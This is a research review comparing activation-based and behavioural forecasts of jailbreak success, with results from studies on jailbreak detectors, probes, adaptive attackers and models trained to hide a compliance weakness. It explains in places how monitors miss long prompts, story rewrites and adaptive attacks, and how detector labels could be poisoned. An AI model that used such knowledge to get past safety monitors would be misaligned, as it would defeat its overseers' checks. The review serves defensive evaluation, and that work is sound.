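A tester with access to both a model's activations and its record on older formats needs to know which to trust when a new format appears. The best test would build both kinds of predictor with the same models, known formats and budget, then score their forecasts on formats used to build neither. No published study appears to have done this. The closest ones compare models instead of formats, or predict something other than whether a jailbreak succeeds.

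*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) partly compares internal and behavioural tests. In a tampering attack, the tester uses internal access to change a model's weights or activations, then checks whether it answers harmful requests. Success under several kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, correlated with success under held-out prompt attacks, including private ones from the UK AI Security Institute. The study also used regression to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to the results from other prompt attacks improved these predictions, but they were about which models are vulnerable, not which jailbreak formats work.

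*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) mapped how Llama 2's internal features influence one another as the model processes individual prompts. Three measurements of these maps had no significant correlation with jailbreak success. A fourth, which tracks how far an attack reroutes the paths through the map, had a correlation of 0.461. Only 4 of the 30 prompts succeeded, so one or two different outcomes could change that correlation a lot.

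### Naming an attack's category

The largest comparison, *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), tested 40 attack methods, five in each of eight categories, on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Half of the methods rewrite a single prompt. The others build up over several turns, hide instructions in outside data, poison a model's stored memory or tamper with its training.

For each method and model, Guo and colleagues compared 500 pairs of runs, each pair using the same task with and without the attack. They measured how far the attack moved the last prompt token's activation at every layer, then summarised these shifts in an internal profile of eight numbers, such as the average shift and the depth at which the shift was largest. The behavioural profile had only two numbers per model, the attack success rate and the refusal rate.

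They then left out one method at a time, averaged the profiles of the remaining methods in each category, and assigned the omitted method to the category with the closest average. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Profile | Correct category | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |
| Behavioural | 34 of 40 | 85.0% |
| Both | 34 of 40 | 85.0% |

The results for the two kinds of profile differ by a single method, so they are effectively tied. The task also differs from forecasting. The behavioural profile includes the left-out method's own success rate, so a tester would have to run the new attack before using the profile. The internal profile doesn't have this problem, but a tester can usually tell that a prompt is a cipher or a role-play by reading it.

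Knowing the category helps a forecast only if the methods in it succeed at similar rates. On Qwen3-4B, Guo and colleagues' published success rates show that this is true of some categories and badly wrong for others:

| Category | Range of success rates | Average error when forecasting each method from the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and persuasion | 47.6–55.4% | 3 points |
| Ciphers, code and other encodings | 15.8–21.3% | 3 points |
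| Tampering with training | 1.4–87.0% | 26 points |

In the two categories that consist of prompt formats, the category's average success rate would have been a good forecast for this model, without access to its internals. The success rates depend on automated judges, mostly Llama Guard 3, which may have made the methods look more alike than they are. Even so, an internal measure isn't much use for forecasting unless it predicts success better than the category average.

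Guo and colleagues also tested directly whether the internal profiles predict success, using 40,640 attempts with known outcomes. The mean AUROC across combinations of attack and model was 0.512 within a model and 0.518 when they held out both the attack and the model. Prompt length alone gave 0.507 and 0.502, respectively. To catch 95% of the successes, the better of the two internal predictors would also have flagged about 90% of the failures. A detector built from the same models' activations identified whether an attack was present with an AUROC of 0.993, so the activations did contain information about the attacks.

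When the researchers pooled all the attempts, the AUROC for success rose to 0.656. They consider this misleading because a predictor can reach that score just by learning that some attacks and models have higher success rates than others. The objection is fair if the score is used as an alarm for individual prompts. It matters less to a forecaster, who wants to know which formats have higher success rates. But the pool also mixes five models and several definitions of success, so 0.656 doesn't measure how well the profiles rank formats on one model.

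The near-chance result applies to summaries of how far an attack moves the activations. More detailed measurements might still give better predictions. Luo and colleagues' classifier, which used such measurements and was trained on jailbreak success, did much better on held-out formats and modestly beat word frequencies on more varied jailbreaks. But its score also reflected how well it told formats apart, whereas Guo and colleagues' average includes only pairs from the same attack.

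### Models that pass both kinds of test

Both kinds of test can also fail together. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a hidden weakness by training each to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when someone added a particular vector to its activations at one middle layer. The vector was 6% as long as a typical activation.

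They first tested the altered models without intervening. The behavioural tests covered harmless requests, plain harmful requests and fixed jailbreaks. The internal test was a probe they had trained on the original model to separate refusals from compliant answers. They then intervened by searching for small changes to the activations that would make the model comply, pushing the activations along a harmful direction, and fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Each cell below gives the original model's result, then the altered model's.

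| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's gap between unsafe and safe answers | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Compliance after searched activation changes | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Compliance after a push along the harmful direction | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Fine-tuning steps to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

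Neither passive test separated the altered models from the originals. Fixed jailbreaks didn't either, since the altered Llama was easier to jailbreak than its original but the altered Gemma was harder. The interventions separated them clearly. The push along the harmful direction mostly confirms that the training worked, because the models had learned to respond to such a push. The changes found by search are stronger evidence, since the search didn't have access to that direction and random changes of the same size produced compliance in at most 12% of cases.

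Jiang and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes on Llama, using 25 harmful requests. The search succeeded on 52% of the requests with the altered model and 16% with the original. A forecaster who had only the plain-request results and the probe would have expected the two models to be about equally vulnerable. The interventions correctly indicated that the altered model was more vulnerable, although this is one attack on one model.

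The researchers could have chosen a harder internal test than the probe. It used activations from the model's answer, and the altered models' answers were refusals. At the last token of the prompt, however, their activations were close to those of an openly harmful model through the middle layers. A passive measurement there might have exposed the weakness, but the researchers found this pattern by comparing against a harmful version of the same model, which they had to create by fine-tuning.

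It's also unclear whether ordinary training ever produces models like these. Jiang and colleagues ran the interventions on four released safety-trained models, one of them hardened at the level of its activations. Only Qwen 2.5 7B showed a difference in the paired test, complying on 16 of 60 prompts after a push along the harmful direction, compared with 8 after a random push.

### Scores that are meant to save red-teaming

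Several groups have proposed cheap scores to replace or reduce red-teaming. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, start from a model with good safety training and compute its refusal direction at each layer. For any related model, they measure the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations for 11 plain harmful prompts and 11 jailbreaks. If $d$ is the drop in average similarity from the original model, after scaling it to suit the model family, the score is

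$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{100}{1+e^{5(d-0.75)}}.$$

A drop of 0 gives a score of about 98, and a drop of 1 gives about 22. The scaling comes from calibration models whose attack success rates are known.

On 18 held-out models from three families, RAS had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that a model did not comply with, and it ranked 83% of model pairs correctly. These are good results for detecting whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety, but some errors were large. One Gemma variant had a weaker refusal signal than the official model (−0.026 against 0.037 on plain harmful prompts) yet complied less often (7.6% against 23.0%). Every original model gets the same score, however often it complies. The comparison used a separate set of harmful requests rather than a range of formats, and RAS gives each model only one number, so it can't be used to identify which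 format to worry about.

N-GLARE also ranks models, but it doesn't need a related model for reference. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, record activations just before each reply in four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones ($B$), jailbreaks ($J$), repeated plain harmful requests ($P$), and jailbreaks in which refusals replace the model's replies ($R$). At each step, they measure the angle at which the activations move relative to the region that ordinary conversations occupy. They then compare the distributions of angles for two kinds of conversation by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. If $D_s$ is the divergence at stage $s$ of the conversation and $D$ is the total over all stages, the score is

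$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{D(J,B)}{D(P,B)}+\frac{\min_s D_s(J,R)}{\max_s D_s(J,R)}\right].$$

A model scores highly if jailbreaks affect its activations about as strongly as plain harmful requests do, and if the difference between jailbreaks and refusals stays steady throughout the conversation.

Lin and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with one from 21 red-teaming tests, and report strong agreement that weakened slightly as they added models. The ranking depended on which jailbreak conversations they used. Rankings from different datasets had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54, which means that about 23% of model pairs changed order between datasets.

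An overall ranking can leave out a lot, as two models in their results show. Higher numbers mean a safer model, and the last row averages the two parts of the N-GLARE score that the researchers list for each model.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall red-teaming score | 80.0 | 79.4 |
| Score under an adaptive attack | 80.3 | 10.8 |
| Score under an attack that disguises the request | 20.8 | 83.1 |
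| N-GLARE score | 0.16 | 0.59 |

The two models are almost equally safe overall, but each is weak against attacks that the other resists. Even a perfect forecast of the overall score would therefore not have helped decide which attack to test first. N-GLARE also failed to match the overall score here, rating Qwen far safer than Llama. Lin and colleagues' main plots compare models within a family, where N-GLARE's score may be more reliable.

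Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use the model's token scores instead of its activations. Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines how likely it is to come next. The researchers chose lists of phrases typical of compliance and refusal, such as "Certainly" and "I cannot". At each step $t$, they average the ten highest logits on each list and subtract:

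$$S_t=\mu_{\text{comply}}(t)-\mu_{\text{refuse}}(t).$$

A negative value means that refusal words are ahead. Over 720 attempts, covering three attacks on four models, the time until refusal words were first ahead predicted success with an AUROC of 0.784. Searching the finished answer for refusal keywords did almost as well, at 0.748. Within the 12 combinations of attack and model, the keyword search was slightly better on average (0.702 compared with 0.679).

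Most of these predictions require at least part of the answer. The logits before the first token can be computed from the prompt alone, and their AUROC was 0.680. Park and colleagues also tested activations on the same attempts, so this is one of the fairer comparisons available. At the first token of the answer, the average AUROC was 0.699 for the logit margin, 0.725 for a refusal-type direction and 0.765 for a classifier trained on activations. Internal access helped a little, but the researchers didn't hold out any formats when they compared these methods.

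Park and colleagues designed their method mainly to diagnose attacks, by placing each combination of attack and model on a two-dimensional map. The map can show that two models with similar success rates fail at different points in the answer, but a tester must already know which attempts succeeded to draw it. The logits are more directly useful for stopping attacks in progress. Halting any answer in which refusal words hadn't taken the lead within five tokens cut the attacks' success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. This rule stopped no plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of harmless requests presented in an attack's format.

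### Access, labels and cost

| Method | Access needed | Labels needed beforehand | Work for each new case | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and judging | responses | none | full answers and a judge | formats or models |
| Success-trained probe | activations | judged answers from the same model | one pass per prompt | prompts, possibly formats |
| RAS | activations | success rates of reference and calibration models | one pass for each of 22 prompts | related models |
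| N-GLARE | activations | none | one pass per conversation turn | models |
| Logit margin | logits for the chosen words | none for the margin, judged answers for the map | one pass, or part of an answer | attempts |
| Interventions | weights and activations | none | a search or fine-tuning run per model | models |

Outside testers of closed models can't use most of these methods because they lack the necessary access. Even the logit margin requires more information than companies usually provide. Park and colleagues simulated an interface that reveals only the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each step. Only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens were among them, and the resulting margin barely correlated with the full one. Outsiders who want to rank models can instead use behavioural geometry, which Helm and colleagues use to estimate susceptibility from a few responses.

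RAS can save a lot of time, but the saving depends on which success rates the tester already has. Huang and colleagues already had them for the calibration models, and RAS then scored five Llama variants in 907 seconds, compared with 2,862 seconds for sampling and judging. For Gemma, the times were 392 and 31,548 seconds. For a single Llama variant, RAS took 545 seconds and ordinary testing took 572. If the tester first had to measure success rates for, say, five reference and calibration models, and each took as long as an ordinary test, RAS would save time overall only with seven or more new variants. None of these times includes choosing the layers, which the researchers did by hand.

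N-GLARE reportedly uses less than 1% of the tokens and running time of red-teaming. The token figure favours N-GLARE because it counts a whole pass through a prompt as one token, however long the prompt is. The method also reuses existing jailbreak conversations, while the red-teaming in the comparison had to create new ones. Someone would still have to write the prompts for a new format.

Probes trained on jailbreak success take little compute to run, but training one can require thousands of judged answers. That effort could make sense for a developer who expects to screen many new formats, but not for someone who wants to check only one.

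### A fair test

A fair test would use several models and at least a few dozen formats, because chance correlations are larger when there are fewer formats. If a predictor has no skill, its rank correlation with the true success rates will typically be about 0.33 in either direction with ten formats, and about 0.16 with 40. The test would also hold out whole families of formats and some of the base requests.

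Each predictor would forecast the success rate of every held-out format, for the same requests and number of attempts. As Mu points out, automated judges use different definitions of success, so the test needs a single definition and a human check of the labels in each format. The main scores would be the average error in percentage points and the rank correlation across formats on each model. The researchers should separately report AUROC within each format, since a predictor can rank formats well but prompts within them poorly, or the reverse.

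The test also needs simple competitors:

- the average success rate of all known formats
- the average for the same category of format
- prompt length
- a classifier that uses only the prompt's text

The text classifier may be hard to beat on average. In Guo and colleagues' detection experiment, a text classifier caught 92.7% of attacks from held-out methods, compared with 81.1% for the main internal detector, at almost the same false alarm rate. But the classifier caught none of the attacks from one method, while the internal detector caught at least half of the attacks from every method. A fair test should therefore include results for the worst format as well as the average.

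Equal budgets are harder to arrange. An internal predictor can process prompts in the new format without producing any answers. A behavioural predictor with the same budget could sample and judge a few answers, and even a small sample is informative. If the true success rate is $p$, an estimate from $n$ independent attempts on randomly chosen requests has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

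If a format succeeds 20% of the time, 16 attempts estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points. An internal forecast that is typically off by 10 points is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 16 judged answers, and one that is off by 5 points is about as accurate as an estimate from 64. The test should compare the predictors at several numbers of judged answers in the new format, starting with zero, and account for the training labels and computing time each predictor needs. It should also include a predictor that combines internal and behavioural evidence, because a developer with full access can use both.

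Researchers comparing the two kinds of test should fix the layers, prompts, thresholds, judge and method of analysis, then publish a forecast for each held-out format before anyone samples answers in it. Guo and colleagues' protocol similarly forbids using final test results to revise the method, and any correction invalidates the runs it affects. Including one of Jiang and colleagues' altered models, without identifying it to the forecasters, would also test whether either kind of predictor can find a weakness that training has hidden.

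## Attackers who adapt and attacks that change

A predictor that does well on held-out formats can still fail once a model is in public use, because attackers keep only the prompts that work. They end up with prompts that the model or its filter handles unusually badly, whereas researchers don't choose held-out formats to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

Even random variations of a prompt can get through if an attacker tries enough of them. An attacker who learns from each result will usually need fewer tries, because similar prompts tend to get past a filter for similar reasons. Curves fitted to repeated random attempts account for the number of tries but not for what an attacker learns from them.

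### Fixed prompts and a trained attacker

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The fixed test used jailbreaks written in advance for about 100 harmful requests, apparently one per request. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each target, with a judge's harm score as the reward. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each request and was shown the results of earlier ones. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded.

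They also tested two defended versions of each model. Output training teaches a model to answer a disguised request as the original model answers the plain one. Activation training instead makes the activations just before the answer match those for the plain request. Each cell below gives the success rate of the fixed prompts, then the share of requests on which the trained attacker succeeded.

| Model | Undefended | Output training | Activation training |
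|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2%, 94% | 0.0%, 1% | 4.5%, 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0%, 97% | 0.0%, 15% | 1.0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6%, 100% | 18.4%, 30% | 0.0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2%, 100% | 51.0%, 36% | 2.4%, 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5%, 88% | 14.3%, 57% | 11.2%, 33% |

On the fixed prompts, the undefended GPT-OSS looks about six times as safe as Gemma. But the trained attacker succeeded on nearly every request against both models, and slightly more often against GPT-OSS. A forecast based on the fixed prompts would have greatly underestimated the attacker's success rate against GPT-OSS and ranked the two models in the wrong order.

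The jump from 12.2% to 94% should not be credited entirely to adaptation, because the two figures measure different things. If every attempt on GPT-OSS had an independent 12.2% chance of success, 40 attempts would break more than 99% of requests even if the attacker learned nothing. The real figure would be lower because some requests are much harder than others, but Shah and colleagues didn't report how often the fixed prompts succeed when they also get 40 tries.

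The prompt injection results are better evidence that learning matters. Fixed injections worked 2.5% of the time on the output-trained Qwen3-8B, while an attacker trained against it succeeded at least once in eight tries on 94.4% of test cases. Eight independent tries at 2.5% would succeed at least once in no more than 18% of cases. The 2.5% is an average over four types of attack. If one type produced all the successes, it worked 10% of the time, and eight tries with it would still succeed at least once in only 57% of cases.

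Tests with fixed prompts can also rank defences in the wrong order. On Phi-4, output training stopped every fixed jailbreak and activation training let 1% through, but the trained attacker broke 15% of requests on the output-trained version and none on the activation-trained one. One likely reason is that output training ties refusal to the model's written reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with a passage that favoured compliance, the activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the output-trained models lost much of their resistance. However, activation training lowered GPT-OSS's score on a general knowledge test from 83.1% to 75.2%.

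A trained attacker's low success rate doesn't prove that a model is safe. On the output-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the attacker broke fewer requests in 40 tries than the fixed prompts did, so it can't have been close to the best possible attacker. On the output-trained Phi-4, it broke 67% of the 15 requests it had practised on but only 6% of the 85 it hadn't. Someone who trains an attacker on the single request they care about may therefore do far better than the average suggests.

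Fixed prompt sets are still useful for checking whether an update has made a model easier to jailbreak, and for estimating what people who copy prompts from the internet can do. They are poor evidence of what a determined attacker can do. A forecast should therefore specify the attacker as well as the judge and the number of attempts, and a forecast for adaptive attackers needs results from adaptive attacks.

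Access to a model's internals can also help attackers. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Before Decoding* that an internal refusal signal can guide an automated search for jailbreaks.

### Detectors that go out of date

Attacks also change as people invent and share new formats, even when no one is targeting a particular filter. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how quickly this makes a detector less accurate. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, then trained a small language model on the first month's data to tell the two apart. With no further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

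The researchers then retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts, treating them all as correct. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, this self-updating detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the frozen one. Retraining every week on correct human labels also gave 99.7%.

Self-updating works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for last week's detector to label most of them correctly. The researchers tested this limit by starting with one week of labelled data instead of a month. At a 0.3% false alarm rate, the self-updating detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6% when retrained monthly. With human labels, it caught 99.8% on either schedule. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save money, worked worse than using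 all of it and slightly worse than not retraining.

The traffic is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and Piet and colleagues sampled from them according to the votes. The same templates therefore recur for months, which makes the jailbreaks easier to detect. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did could look for prompts that it labels harmless, and the weekly retraining would then train it to repeat the mistake.

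For entirely new attacks, the researchers built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does, regardless of how it looks. When a response seems harmful, the monitor separates the format from the request and tries the format with ten other harmful requests on a small model. If at least five different kinds of harm appear in the responses, it reports a jailbreak. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses, fewer than the self-updating detector did.

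The monitor, however, did better than the self-updating detector on two kinds of automatically generated suffix that were absent from the data. Among the prompts that produced harmful responses, the monitor caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-updating detector caught 10% and 14%. There were only 56 distinct suffixes, each combined with 50 requests, so the percentages could be quite different for other attacks. The monitor misses jailbreaks that work for only one request, because it looks for formats that work on many.

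Because the monitor measures whether a format works, forecasters can also use it to collect training examples for a predictor of whether formats succeed. These examples need new labels whenever the developer retrains the model.

### Problems that appeared in deployment

Google DeepMind faced a different kind of change, in prompt length, when it built probes to detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. It trained the probes mostly on short prompts, because Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens and training on ones that long takes a lot of computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a linear probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts. A more flexible probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9%.

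A probe that averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt can miss a harmful request when the prompt is long. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 9, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens that contains the same request, the average is −0.98, so the probe doesn't flag it.

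The redesigned probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, that gives 9 for both prompts. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, without any training on long prompts. Taking a maximum can cause false positives, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

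Training directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Changing the design was not enough by itself, and the researchers conclude that probes also need varied training data. Their data included conversations that gradually turn malicious, and also harmless security questions that look like attacks. The redesigned probe still missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns.

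The redesign did little against attackers who adapt. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks in a set of existing jailbreaks, but 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The test was not very demanding, since the researchers used a single rewrite after finding that a more elaborate method with repeated feedback worked no better. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

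Detectors can also raise more false alarms in use than laboratory scores suggest. Tehabsim and colleagues set detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. The detector that compares a prompt's activations with reference examples flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. Real users' prompts are less tidy than curated instructions, and they scored higher.

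Resetting the thresholds on real prompts fixed most of this, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Vicuna, the linear probe's average detection rate across twelve kinds of attack fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. The table shows results for four detectors on Llama 3 after the reset, at two limits on false alarms.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% limit | Caught at 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference activations | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
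| Comparison of gradients | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Refusal signal in hidden layers | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

At the 1% limit, the detector with the best AUROC caught less than half as many attacks as the linear probe, and no internal detector caught more than 41.6% on any of the four models. Some results were also sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Detection of one suffix attack on Llama 2 rose from 11% to 100% as the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

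When jailbreaks are rare, most alarms can be false even with a 1% limit on false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector that catches 41.6% of them and flags 1% of everything else will raise about 10,400 alarms, and only 4% of those will be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but it is hardly acceptable if an alarm blocks the user.

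These tests used published attacks on older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody had designed the attacks to evade the detectors. Detection rates against an adaptive attacker would probably be lower.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, is similarly cautious about internal monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved towards work that can help safety soon. Internal monitoring has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is mainly concerned with misbehaviour that starts with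 the model rather than jailbreaks, but unreliable readings of internal activity would make both harder to detect.

### Combining forecasts, monitoring and retesting

Operators can avoid some of these weaknesses by using each tool for what it does well. In the Gemini study, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide, and it used a small fraction of the compute needed to run the language model on every prompt. Google has since put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini.

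The monitor and the self-updating detector from Piet and colleagues' study can work together. The monitor would have caught 75% of the harmful jailbreaks the detector missed. Because it raises more false alarms, the researchers suggest sending its reports to people, who could confirm a new format before adding examples to the detector's training data. That would also make it harder for an attacker to corrupt the training labels.

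Someone still has to look for attacks that haven't appeared in traffic. Anthropic pays outsiders through bug bounties to find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of matching or exceeding the hundreds of participants with an internal method. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties run against its biological weapons filters between April and September. Such a system is valuable partly because an operator can rerun it whenever the model or filter changes. But it may miss jailbreaks that people find, so equal totals wouldn't be a good reason to drop the bounties.

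A forecast can help decide where to direct this effort first. An operator might rank the untried formats by predicted success, run an adaptive attacker on the highest-ranked ones, and spend part of the budget on a random sample from the rest to check the forecast. If none of 300 independent attempts in the low-ranked formats succeeds, the true success rate for prompts like those is probably below 1% (the usual rule of thumb for a 95% limit is three divided by the number of attempts). A single success in a format with a forecast near zero would justify testing that format properly. Neither result puts a limit on what an attacker could find by searching.

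The operator would need to repeat this for each new version of the model, since a format can become more dangerous between releases, as one-shot persuasion did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The operator would also need to retest whenever the filter changes, and count false alarms again on recent prompts from real users. Comparing the old forecasts with the new results would show whether the predictor is getting worse. If it starts to miss formats that work, the operator should stop using it to decide which tests to skip, even if it still ranks the familiar formats well.
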